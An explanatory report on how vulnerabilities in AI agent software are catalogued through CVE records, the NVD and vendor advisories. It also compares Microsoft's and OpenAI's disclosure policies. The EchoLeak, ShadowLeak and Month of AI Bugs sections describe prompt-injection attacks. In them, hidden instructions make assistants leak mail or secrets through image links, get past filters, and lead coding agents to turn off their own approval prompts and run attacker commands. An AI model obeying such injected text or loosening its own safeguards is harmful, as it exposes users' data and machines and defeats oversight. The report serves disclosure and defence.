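# Tracking security flaws and incidents in AI agent software: CVE records, vendor advisories and researcher reports

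## How a flaw in agent software becomes a public record

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a browser or a mailbox. Like other software, agents have vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a product's security. People who run agents need to learn about these flaws in time to update. For most software, the standard source is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an international catalogue that gives each publicly known vulnerability one number, the CVE ID, and one entry, the CVE record.

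CVE, which began in 1999, suits products that have a name, a version number and an owner willing to acknowledge flaws. Agent software often lacks at least one of these. Its flaws are therefore also reported in vendor advisories, GitHub advisories, researchers' websites, lists of flaws that attackers exploit, and incident databases. These sources overlap only partly, so someone who follows only CVE records will miss some of what the others report. How much they miss, and why, depends on how records are created.

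### Who owns which part of an agent

The language model comes from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An agent framework is the software that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results to the model. Langflow, OpenClaw and PraisonAI are agent frameworks, each with its own maintainers. The tools are separate programs. Many of them connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to tools and data, and the program on the tool's side of the connection is called an MCP server. Many users install none of this software and instead rent a hosted service, where one company runs all of it on its own computers.

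An AI agent and the tools it uses can have different owners. For example, *nist-nvd-mcp-server* is an MCP server that lets an agent search the US government's vulnerability database. A developer who uses the name cyanheads on GitHub wrote it, not the government, and offers set-up instructions for Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. If the server had a flaw, cyanheads would be the natural party to announce it, rather than the government or the makers of those four products, and a customer who reads only Anthropic's notices would not hear about it. A hosted service, by contrast, has one owner, who can repair a flaw overnight. Since customers have nothing to install, the owner may see no reason to tell them about the flaw.

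Prompt injection involves all these layers. It is text placed in material an agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a code comment, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. The model fails to distinguish its user's instructions from a stranger's, the framework lets the model act on them, and a tool carries out the harmful action, so the owner of each layer can blame the owner of the next.

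### One flaw, from discovery to advisory

Suppose versions 3.0 to 3.4.0 of Larkspur, a fictional open-source agent framework, pass text from documents to the shell without checking it. An attacker could then plant a document that makes Larkspur run the attacker's command on the user's machine.

A researcher notices this flaw in March. She might be a hobbyist, a consultant or, increasingly, someone running an AI tool that audits code. She doesn't have to tell anyone. She can keep the flaw to herself, sell it, or describe it on her own site the same evening. If she publishes it that way, the flaw is public but has no CVE number.

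She chooses coordinated disclosure, which means she reports the flaw privately to Larkspur's maintainers and agrees not to publish for a set time while they fix it. The CVE Program does not require a particular disclosure policy, so the parties set the terms themselves. Many reports go no further than this stage because a small project has no security contact or nobody answers.

The maintainers then triage the report by trying to reproduce the fault and deciding whether it is a vulnerability. For CVE purposes, the term is defined in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August. The definition covers "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit, with a harmful effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of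 an explicit or implicit security policy".

Larkspur's flaw clearly breaches an implicit policy, since nobody wants strangers running commands. The case is harder when no shell is involved, as when an agent follows instructions on a web page and sends a stranger a summary of its user's mailbox. The user would certainly call that a breach too, but a vendor whose manual warns that the agent may follow text it reads could answer that the user accepted the risk.

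Both sides can find support in the CVE rules. They forbid refusing a CVE ID solely because of the type of technology, and they list artificial intelligence as an example. They also tell an organisation that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort to err on the side of assigning an ID. Insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities, although an exception allows well-documented and widely known defaults to go without an ID. Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count. A filter that tries to spot prompt injection is arguably such a technique, so getting a sentence past one would usually not qualify for a CVE ID unless the filter had a specific fault. If a supplier says its product has a vulnerability, others should agree.

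### Who hands out the number

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign a CVE ID, and only within its published scope. Some CNAs are vendors that assign IDs to flaws in their own products. Others are researchers, bug bounty companies or national response teams. Larkspur's maintainers are not a CNA, but GitHub is, and it assigns IDs to flaws in projects hosted on its platform when the maintainers ask. At the Larkspur maintainers' request, GitHub reserves an ID, which has no public details yet.

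The CVE Program describes a hierarchy above the CNAs, in which Top-Level Roots report to a Board. Each Top-Level Root runs its own tree of Roots, which handle management, and CNAs, which assign IDs and publish records. Each tree may also have one CNA of last resort. In April 2026 the two Top-Level Roots were the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sponsors the program, and MITRE, the nonprofit that runs it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was then joining as a third and hoped to have the status by early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Cybersecurity Agency ENISA Seeks Top-Tier Status in CVE Program* (2026).

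The CNA with the most fitting scope gets the first chance to assign a CVE ID, and for a vendor's own product that is usually the vendor. Under this "right of first refusal", the party with the most to lose from an embarrassing record often decides first. If the flaw is already public, a CNA that declines or stays silent for 72 hours loses its turn. A Root then has to judge whether there is a vulnerability and, if so, direct another CNA to assign an ID within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to open a dispute. These rules set no such deadline for disputes, which gives a researcher in a hurry some reason to publish the flaw first.

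The August revision closed a gap that affects bug bounties by requiring each CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning the ID or publishing the record. A CNA that requires a confidentiality agreement for every report loses its first claim to assign the ID, and the researcher can request one from another CNA.

When a supplier has no CNA, or there is a valid dispute over a CNA's refusal, the request often goes to MITRE, the CNA of last resort for its own tree. Such disputes are common with CNAs that have a "bug bar", a risk threshold below which they assign nothing. MITRE prefers the supplier to make the request but accepts one from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable. The finder has to name what is affected, classify the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. MITRE does not mediate between finder and supplier, or publish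 a record while the flaw's essential details are still secret. It works "breadth-first", covering many flaws in little detail, so its records tend to lack severity scores and weakness types. A small agent project without a CNA is therefore likely to get a record that lacks this information, if it gets one at all.

Deciding how many CVE IDs a flaw receives also takes judgement. Products that share the same vulnerable code share one ID. If products implement a common specification insecurely when a secure implementation is possible, each vulnerable implementation gets its own. A flaw in software that uses MCP can therefore produce one record or hundreds, depending on which rule applies.

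### From the fix to the CVE record

The maintainers release Larkspur 3.4.1 in May. CNAs should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix exists. The greater danger is that maintainers fix a flaw quietly, list the fix under "improvements" and publish nothing more. Owners of hosted services can do this most easily. The CVE rules recommend disclosing a flaw and assigning it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or if outsiders need to act or assess their risk. They use SHOULD for this recommendation and MUST for requirements. If a CVE record covers a flaw that exists only in hosted services, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

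Larkspur's maintainers publish an advisory, a notice that names the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. They write it as a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), which has its own identifier beginning with "GHSA" and may or may not also have a CVE ID. It usually describes the package and its versions well because the people who wrote the code wrote the notice. These advisories cover only flaws that maintainers choose to publish and GitHub has reviewed, and they don't show whether anyone is attacking those flaws.

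The notice then goes from GitHub to OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities), an open format and database that tie advisories to exact package versions or individual code changes. A developer's tool can look up "Larkspur 3.3.2" in OSV and get an exact match. OSV is a poor place to look for flaws in hosted or closed products, which have no public package to match.

GitHub then publishes the CVE record. It should do so within 24 hours of making the ID public and must do so within 72. The record has to identify at least one product, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to a separate public reference. That reference must be published before the record or at the same time. The record is therefore not meant to be the first public notice of a flaw, and people who watch only CVE records will often learn of flaws later than others do.

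CNAs should identify the type of flaw using CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration), a catalogue of kinds of software weakness. Larkspur's flaw would probably fall under CWE-78, which covers commands that reach the operating system unchecked. A CWE label helps people count and compare flaws, but it doesn't show how severe a particular flaw is. In Larkspur's case, it also wouldn't show that the attack began with a planted document.

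The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the scorer answers eight questions, such as whether an attack can come over the network, whether it depends on a user's action and how much it harms confidentiality. A formula turns the answers into a score. A CVE record does not have to include a score, but by August 2025 nearly 80 per cent of the CVE program's participants were supplying them, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

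In the same evaluation, three of the office's security specialists scored a random sample of vulnerabilities, with two of them working separately on each one. The two sets of answers agreed in full in 8 of the 69 completed pairs, or 12 per cent. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 07/16/2026* (2026) compares government scoring with that of VulnCheck, a company that is also a CNA. The two sides differed on at least four of the eight answers for CVE-2026-56264. VulnCheck judged that an attack was complex and needed no user action, while the government analyst judged that it was simple but did need user action. User involvement is harder to judge with agents, because an agent may open a malicious page by itself during a task its user started an hour earlier. Scorers can reasonably differ on whether that user took part, and the score depends on their answer. Even an undisputed score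 measures severity in general and doesn't account for the likelihood of an attack or the reader's own set-up.

### The NVD and the change of April 2026

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains, automatically copies the new record within about an hour of publication. Analysts used to then enrich the record by adding a severity score, a weakness type, useful references and a machine-readable list of the affected products. Many security tools rely on those additions, especially the product list.

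On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up enriching everything. It now gives priority to three categories, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) sets out in full:

- vulnerabilities in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV);
- vulnerabilities in software that the US federal government uses;
- vulnerabilities in "critical software", as a 2021 executive order defines it.

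KEV is a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, so a flaw without a CVE ID cannot be listed even if attackers are using it. Federal civilian agencies have two weeks to deal with each entry. A flaw may be missing from KEV because nobody has exploited it or because nobody has reported an attack.

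All other new records still enter the NVD, with the label "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment". NIST (2026) also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA had supplied one. It moved the backlog of unenriched records with an NVD date before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Anyone can email NIST to ask it to enrich a particular record, and it will take up requests as resources allow. NIST conceded that its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws.

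NIST gave the volume of submissions as the reason. Submissions rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

The Inspector General's account is more critical of NIST. The backlog began when NIST let its enrichment contract lapse in February 2024, and it grew from about 13,000 records that June to over 27,000 by the end of 2025, while the agency had no strategic plan for the database. The evaluators estimated that a fully trained team working on nothing else could have processed some 5,300 records a month in mid-2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 48,171 CVEs for 2025, or about 4,000 a month, which such a team could have handled. The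 60,000 or more that the evaluators projected for 2026 would have brought it close to its limit. Mismanagement therefore probably explains much of the backlog, though the growing volume meant that NIST could not have kept its old promise much longer anyway.

Agent frameworks such as Larkspur are not on the critical-software list, which includes operating systems, web browsers, identity systems, backup tools and software for remote access. A browser with a built-in agent might qualify as a browser, and a library can qualify in specific cases if listed software depends on it. Otherwise, Larkspur's record gets priority only if a federal agency uses the framework, or if attackers exploit the flaw and CISA adds it to its KEV catalogue. In that last case, NIST aims to enrich the record within a day of hearing from CISA, according to The Record's *NIST to limit work on CVE entries as submissions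 surge* (2026). However, of 226 KEV entries from 2024 and 2025 that the Inspector General checked, 34 per cent had taken longer than one weekday.

### What the scanner sees

In the last step, a vulnerability scanner alerts someone who runs Larkspur. The scanner keeps an inventory of installed software and compares it with lists of affected products. The NVD's list uses CPE (Common Platform Enumeration), a scheme of standard product names, with version ranges attached. If the analysts never write the CPE entry, a scanner that depends on it raises no alert for Larkspur 3.3.2, and its output is the same as for a machine with no flaw.

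The product list is the hardest to replace of the details that enrichment used to add. CISA's parallel program, Vulnrichment, still supplies severity scores and weakness types, which the NVD displays. But CISA stopped writing the product entries, known as CPE entries, in December 2024, partly because they took so long. That left NIST as the only government source for them.

Scanners have other ways to find a match. CVE records include their own statement of affected products, usually from the CNA, and the NVD has begun to show it more prominently. BaseFortify's *Make Sense of It All* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2026-12576, a flaw in a Delta industrial controller for which the NVD had no CPE entry. The CVE record named the model and listed versions through 1.06.00 as affected, which is enough to flag a controller running 1.05.00. The point holds, though BaseFortify has an interest in making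 it because it sells such matching. BaseFortify also notes that packages and libraries fit awkwardly into CPE, and most agent frameworks are distributed as packages. Tenable, a large scanner vendor, states that it builds its checks from vendors' advisories and does not depend on the NVD. Whether Larkspur's users get their alert therefore depends on which scanner they bought and whether its maker monitors GitHub.

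In August, NIST asked the public for ideas on how to make its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) more automated (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). It has also begun work on an AI agent to help with enrichment, according to *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), NIST's notice for a September talk. Faster analysis would help with thin records, but not with flaws that never receive a record. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) lists missing entries among the everyday complaints about vulnerability databases, along with slow and conflicting ones.

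### Flaws, techniques and events

Some of what is missing from CVE was never eligible, because CVE catalogues vulnerabilities and much of the news about agents concerns something else. Prompt injection gets no CVE ID because it is an attack technique, a method that works against many products. Larkspur's unchecked path to the shell is a vulnerability because it is in one product, whose maintainers can remove it. If a thief used that path to steal a company's passwords, the theft would be an incident, meaning an event in which harm or unauthorised access occurred.

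Techniques, vulnerabilities and incidents often occur together, but any of them can occur alone. A researcher can demonstrate a technique that no vendor accepts as a flaw in its product. Most vulnerabilities never lead to a known incident. An agent with broad permissions can delete a customer's files through misjudgement, which is an incident with no flaw for a new version to fix. Tampered software is a borderline case. Under the CVE rules, general-purpose malware must not count as a vulnerability, but a legitimate product that someone has modified to be malicious may count, at the CNA's discretion.

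Separate databases track incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects reports of harm involving AI systems, mostly from the press. Its entries describe events and seldom name an affected software version, so they are of little use to vulnerability scanners.

| Type of source | Who publishes | What it records | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor advisory (including a GHSA) | The product's owner or maintainers | The flaw, affected versions and the fix | Flaws the owner disputes or repairs quietly |
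| Researcher's site | The finder | How the flaw works, and often the history of the report | Later fixes; data that a scanner can read |
| Database (CVE, NVD, OSV) | CNAs, NIST, open-source projects | An identifier and affected products; sometimes severity and weakness type | Flaws without a number or a package; since April 2026, many NVD product lists |
| Exploited-flaw list (KEV) | CISA | Flaws with a CVE ID and evidence of attacks | Unreported attacks, and attacks on flaws without a CVE ID |
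| Incident tracker | Volunteers, researchers, public bodies | Harmful events and who suffered them | Affected versions, and flaws nobody has yet used |

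## EchoLeak: a CVE for a hosted assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that runs on Microsoft's servers and answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and Teams chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, then the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee an email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and Microsoft gave it the number CVE-2025-32711. Copilot's customers had nothing to install, which raises the question of what a CVE record is for when only the vendor can act on it.

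### How an unopened email could leak data

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, classifies the attack as a prompt injection. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions that read like an ordinary business request. The employee doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot a question, it searches her mailbox and files for relevant text. If the results include the email, Copilot may follow its instructions to find the most sensitive information available and put it in the web address of an image. Her browser loads the image automatically, and the request carries the information to the attacker.

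Microsoft had a filter to catch injected instructions, another to remove outside links from Copilot's replies, and a list of sites the browser could load images from. Aim Labs got past all three. Getting past the first filter alone would probably not have earned a CVE ID, since such filters are inherently imperfect. The other two defences had specific gaps that Microsoft could close. Ravia counts three vulnerabilities in the main chain, which has a single CVE ID. The rules recommend separate IDs for flaws that a vendor can fix independently, so another CNA might have issued more than one.

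Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the earlier conversation and any documents it had fetched. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented this.

Microsoft reserved the CVE ID on 9 April and finished repairing its servers in May, according to the CVE record and the timeline in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study. Microsoft and Aim Labs went public on 11 June, about five months after the report. Microsoft told customers that they didn't need to do anything and that it knew of no attacks. It then added EchoLeak to that month's Patch Tuesday list, its regular batch of security fixes, bringing the total to 68, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*.

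### What the record contains

GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the whole CVE record. The record's one-sentence description attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and doesn't mention email. The weakness type is CWE-74, a broad category for injection flaws. The version field contains only a dash, so a scanner can't tell a repaired Copilot from a vulnerable one.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (critical), and an NVD analyst scored it 7.5 (high). They differed on two of the eight CVSS metrics. Microsoft judged that the harm could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, while the NVD analyst judged that neither could happen. Both rated the attack as needing no user interaction, although nothing leaks until the employee asks Copilot a question.

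The CVE record for EchoLeak was published on the day the flaw became public, and the NVD had a copy within 53 minutes. The record doesn't explain how the attack worked or what it exposed, but it links to Aim's website, which does. It also doesn't show when the exposure began or ended. Those dates are what customers of a hosted service most need, because they help show who was affected, as version numbers do for installed software. The CVE Program allows CNAs to identify an affected product by dates, but Microsoft didn't supply any.

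### Microsoft's policy on cloud flaws

Cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws they had fixed unless customers had to act. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced on 27 June that the company would issue CVE IDs for critical vulnerabilities in its cloud services, whether or not customers had to do anything. It cited the CVE rule on when to disclose a flaw, stressing that the rule makes serious harm reason enough, even if customers can do nothing.

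Microsoft expected some customers to find these records a nuisance, so it added a column to its online list of updates showing whether a flaw needs customer action, and a matching filter for people who download the data. It also treats the "exclusively-hosted-service" tag as a sign that customers don't need to act, although the tag means only that the product is hosted. A customer who hides every tagged record could miss a flaw in another vendor's hosted product that requires action, such as replacing a leaked password.

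Microsoft has continued this practice, publishing eight such CVEs at once in May 2026. TechBriefly's *Microsoft confirms critical cloud vulnerabilities no action needed* (2025) quotes Microsoft's stock wording from an earlier batch, which described each flaw as "fully mitigated". Security Point Break (2026) argued that customers should still read such CVEs, because customers remain responsible for their own settings and for how much data the next flaw in the same service could expose.

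A company that learns of EchoLeak from the notice can reconsider how much of its data Copilot should be able to read. It can also search its logs for suspicious emails and unusual Copilot activity from before the fix. That search may be inconclusive, because the attack sent stolen data out through one of Microsoft's own services, and a company's network logs might show only traffic to Microsoft. Customers therefore depend heavily on Microsoft's assurance that nobody exploited the flaw.

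Copilot's audit log, which should show the files Copilot has opened, had a separate fault. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, found that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without logging it, as he describes in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. Microsoft fixed the fault and rated it "important", one step below critical, but didn't issue a CVE. It also chose not to notify customers, according to Korman's account in Briefly's *Microsoft mum about M365 Copilot on-demand security bypass*, and he went public after it told him so. Cyber Security News' *Copilot Vulnerability Breaks Audit Logs* points out that customers' logs from before the fix may be incomplete.

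The audit-log flaw was less severe than EchoLeak but left customers with more to do. A company that had relied on those logs in an investigation, or in a report to a regulator, might have had to reopen the matter. Microsoft's threshold is based on severity, which is a poor guide to who needs to know. The CVE rule that Microsoft cited in 2024 would have covered the audit-log flaw despite its lower severity, because the rule also recommends disclosure when customers have a risk to assess.

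CVE IDs also let outsiders count how often a vendor repeats the same kind of mistake. EchoLeak was a new version of a leak that Willison (2025), a developer who writes about prompt injection, had already seen in a dozen products. Such counts are fair only if other vendors number their flaws too, because a vendor that pays a researcher's bounty and publishes nothing will look safer than Microsoft.

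### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI is also a CNA, and it published its CVE assignment policy on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025). It generally assigns CVE IDs to flaws in software it distributes, but not to server-side issues. The flaw must be exploitable and important, and someone must have found it outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. Jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), hallucinations and other model behaviour are out of scope, and OpenAI asks people to report them through separate safety channels.

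OpenAI had a flaw similar to EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can read a user's Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email could make the agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's site. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and her employer's monitoring software might not detect it. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August, before publishing the policy. Under the policy, a similar flaw would generally get no CVE ID, so people who watch only CVE records wouldn't hear of it.

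Routinely refusing IDs for server-side flaws seems to conflict with the CVE rule against refusing an ID solely because of the type of technology, which explicitly covers both cloud and AI. OpenAI could reply that the word "generally" in its policy allows exceptions, and that its test is whether users need to act. A CNA that states in advance that it won't assign IDs also loses the right to be first to assign one to a flaw that is already public, without the usual 72-hour wait. It is debatable whether a policy worded with "generally" counts as such a statement.

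The two policies would probably sort common agent flaws as follows:

| Flaw | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| An installed agent runs a stranger's commands because of a coding error | Yes | Generally yes, if an outsider reports it and it is important |
| A hosted assistant leaks a user's mailbox, as in EchoLeak | Yes, if Microsoft rates it critical | Generally no |
| A hosted assistant leaves gaps in the customer's audit log | Not promised; Microsoft issued no CVE in the 2025 case | Generally no |
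| A hosted flaw requires customers to replace their passwords | Probably yes, since they have to act | Unclear; server-side flaws generally get none |
| A user talks the model into producing forbidden text | Probably no | No |

It is less clear whether OpenAI would assign a CVE to a prompt injection against an installed agent, which isn't among its listed exclusions. A coding agent might read a stranger's file and run a command from it without asking the user. If the agent skipped an approval step, OpenAI could fix that step and assign a CVE. But if the user had turned approvals off and the model followed the file's instructions, OpenAI could call the result model behaviour and not assign one. Microsoft labelled EchoLeak "Ai command injection", which shows that it will treat a prompt injection as a flaw in its product, at least when company data can leak.

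### The dispute over numbering hosted flaws

The argument over whether cloud flaws should get CVE IDs is older than AI assistants. An early CVE rule excluded them, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, called for a change. By April 2022, the CVE Board held that providers could assign IDs to their own cloud flaws if they wished, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2022). The current rules no longer leave that choice entirely to the provider.

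Both sides gave their reasons in January 2026, in a dispute over Convercent, a hosted whistleblowing platform. In December, VulnCheck had assigned CVE IDs to two flaws reported by a researcher using the name Yuffie Kisaragi, but it withdrew both IDs after the platform's owner, EQS Group, objected. NVD's *CVE-2025-34412* states that one ID was withdrawn because the flaw "does not require user action". Sparks (2026), writing for VulnCheck in *Multiple Security Misconfigurations and Customer Enumeration Exposure in Convercent Whistleblowing Platform*, explained that it didn't want to add "unactionable CVE records". Art Manion had already objected in the same thread that the rules allow such records and provide the hosted-service tag for them. Withdrawals at this stage are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found only 85 among some 40,000 CVE records labelled 2025.

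Ermini (2026), EQS's security chief, argued against giving CVE IDs to flaws in hosted services. The IDs were meant to tell people who had installed a program that they needed a patch. Customers of a hosted service can only rely on the provider to fix it, so in Ermini's view disclosure does nothing for them. Ermini also called the two findings trivial, since one concerned missing browser-security settings and the other a customer list that was public by design. If that is right, they would have been weak candidates for CVE IDs even in installed software, and their withdrawal is weak evidence for how to treat a flaw as serious as EchoLeak. The general argument holds for patching, but the Copilot audit-log flaw shows that customers can still have work to do after the provider fixes a flaw.

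EQS said it had told its customers through a private portal. That may be enough for existing customers, but it doesn't reach prospective customers or developers of similar products. When Johansson (2026) took the dispute to a mailing list run by OWASP, a software security nonprofit, Tom Alrich replied that a vulnerability report also warns other developers, whose products may have the same flaw. EchoLeak supports his point, since Ravia warned that other assistants that read untrusted text might be open to similar attacks. Johansson added that customers sometimes do have to act, for example by moving their code to a newer version of a service's programming interface. Jan Thielscher opposed giving CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services, arguing that companies already ask providers for security certificates and have enough to do looking after the software they control.

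Alrich also expected most users to miss the note that a flaw is already fixed and see only that a product they use is "affected". Automated tools can make the same mistake. EPSS is a system that estimates the chance of attackers exploiting a flaw within the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, GCVE's page showed an EPSS estimate of about 7 per cent for EchoLeak, higher than for roughly 94 per cent of CVEs, although Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier. A security team that ranked its work by that number would put EchoLeak ahead of flaws it could patch.

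Alrich recalled that Lisa Olson of Microsoft had proposed a new status in 2024, for records that are neither "affected" nor "not affected". If records had such a status and the dates of exposure, customers could keep hosted flaws out of the patching queue and still know which months of logs to check.

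## The Month of AI Bugs: a researcher's site as a source

When a vendor doesn't give a flaw a CVE ID, the public often learns of it only from the person who found it. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, published 29 numbered posts about AI agents on his site, Embrace The Red, in a series he called the Month of AI Bugs. H. D. Moore ran the first "month of bugs", on web browsers, and Wikiwand's *Month of bugs* lists later ones on Apple's software and the programming language PHP.

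Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists all 29 posts by title. Of these, 27 cover 15 named products, mostly coding agents, which read a developer's project, edit its files and run commands. Of the other two, one covers "deep research" agents in general and one demonstrates a virus that spreads through agents. Rehberger worked on the project on evenings and weekends over several months and reported the flaws to the vendors before publishing them. Every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025).

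In most of the demonstrations, Rehberger hides instructions in a code comment, a web page or a bug report and asks the agent to look at it. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) identifies common results in the first fifteen posts. Some agents sent secrets to an outside server, for instance in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Others ran the attacker's commands, several of them after editing their own settings to loosen their restrictions.

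### How the vendors responded

The table covers ten of the products. The other five are ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, Manus and Cline.

| Product (post number) | What an attacker could do | Reported in 2025 | Position at publication | CVE ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor (4) | Steal secrets | 30 June | Fixed, released 29 July | CVE-2025-54132 |
| Amp (5) | Run commands | Early July | Fixed within days | None mentioned |
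| Devin (6–8) | Run malware, steal secrets, expose files | 6 April | No fix announced | None mentioned |
| OpenHands (10) | Run malware | 13 March | No fix announced | None mentioned |
| Claude Code (11) | Steal secrets | 26 May | Fixed 6 June | CVE-2025-55284 |
| GitHub Copilot (12) | Run commands | 29 June | Fixed 12 August | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Google Jules (13–15) | Steal data, run malware | 21 May to 1 June | Not fully fixed | None mentioned |
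| Amazon Q Developer (18–20) | Steal secrets, run commands | 4 and 5 July, for two of the flaws | Fixed in July | None issued |
| Windsurf (21–23) | Steal secrets | 30 May | No fix announced | None mentioned |
| Kiro (26) | Run commands | 15 July | Fixed by 5 August | None issued |

These vendors all acknowledged Rehberger's reports. Cognition, which makes Devin, then left his questions unanswered for more than 120 days, according to Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*. Windsurf also stopped replying after its acknowledgment. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, took 17 days and two reminders to acknowledge his report and didn't reply when he asked about it again in June, according to the timeline in Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*.

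Google closed one of the Jules reports, saying its team was already tracking the problem, and didn't answer questions about when it would fix it (Embrace The Red's *Jules Zombie Agent*). Another Jules flaw arose because Google's Gemini models tend to follow instructions written in invisible characters. Rehberger first reported this behavior in February 2024 (Embrace The Red's *Google Jules is Vulnerable To Invisible Prompt Injection*).

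Someone watching only CVE records would have learned of the three flaws with CVE IDs at most five days after Rehberger's readers. The Cursor record came out on 1 August, three days before his post, and the Copilot record came out on the same day as his post. CVE Program's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) shows that GitHub reserved the Claude Code ID on 12 August, the day after his post, and published the record on 16 August. Anthropic had fixed that flaw ten weeks before the record came out. The site was more useful for the other seven products, for which the posts give no CVE ID.

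Whoever finds a flaw can sometimes get a CVE number without the vendor's help. Tenable, a scanner vendor and CNA, published CVE-2025-36730 for a flaw that let a filename inject instructions into Windsurf. According to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename*, Windsurf thought an existing warning about untrusted folders reduced the risk. So whether a Windsurf flaw had a CVE record depended partly on who found it.

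### The Copilot post and its CVE record

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes a flaw in Copilot when it works as an agent in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Copilot could write to files in the open project without asking the developer. One of those files held Copilot's settings, including an option to turn off all approval requests. Injected text could make Copilot turn off those requests and then run commands on the developer's computer.

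The matching record is CVE Program's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025).

| Field | Rehberger's post | CVE-2025-53773 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot in VS Code, on Windows, macOS and Linux | Title names Copilot and Visual Studio; the affected list has only Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 |
| Cause | The agent can change its own settings | Command injection (CWE-77) |
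| Source of the attack | Text in code, a web page, a bug report or a tool's reply | Not stated |
| Conditions | The developer has Copilot read the text; the risky setting is available by default | Local attack; needs user interaction but no privileges |
| Effect | Full control of the computer, with the possibility of spreading to other projects | CVSS 7.8 (high) |
| Related problems | The same pattern in Amp; other settings files Copilot could alter | None |
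| Finders | Rehberger, Markus Vervier and Ari Marzouk | None named |
| Dates | Reported 29 June, fixed in August | ID reserved 9 July, record published 12 August |
| Known attacks | Not discussed | None, by CISA's assessment of 13 August |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on a scanner. VS Code and Visual Studio 2022 are different programs despite their similar names. A scanner that matched this record would alert Visual Studio 2022 users but not VS Code users, even though Rehberger had demonstrated the attack in VS Code. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) shows that the NVD's enrichment didn't fix this, since the NVD marked the record as analysed but listed the same Visual Studio versions.

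The record's weakness type, command injection, is also misleading. The usual remedy for command injection is to clean up text before it reaches a command, but here Copilot had permission to change a setting that it should never have controlled. A developer of another agent who read only the record would not know to check for that. Within eight hours of publication, the CVE Program added a link to Rehberger's post in a section separate from Microsoft's. The link helps human readers, but scanners can't use the explanation in the post. The post also doesn't specify which versions have the fix.

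### Why Amazon Q has no CVE

Amazon Q Developer, a coding agent that runs as an add-on to code editors, had a flaw very like Claude Code's. Injected text could make the agent send out a developer's secrets through network commands that it ran without asking. Amazon's flaw didn't receive a CVE ID, though Anthropic's did. In Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*, Rehberger says he reported the flaw to an email address he found on GitHub, and Amazon sent him to a reporting programme whose scope didn't yet include its AI products.

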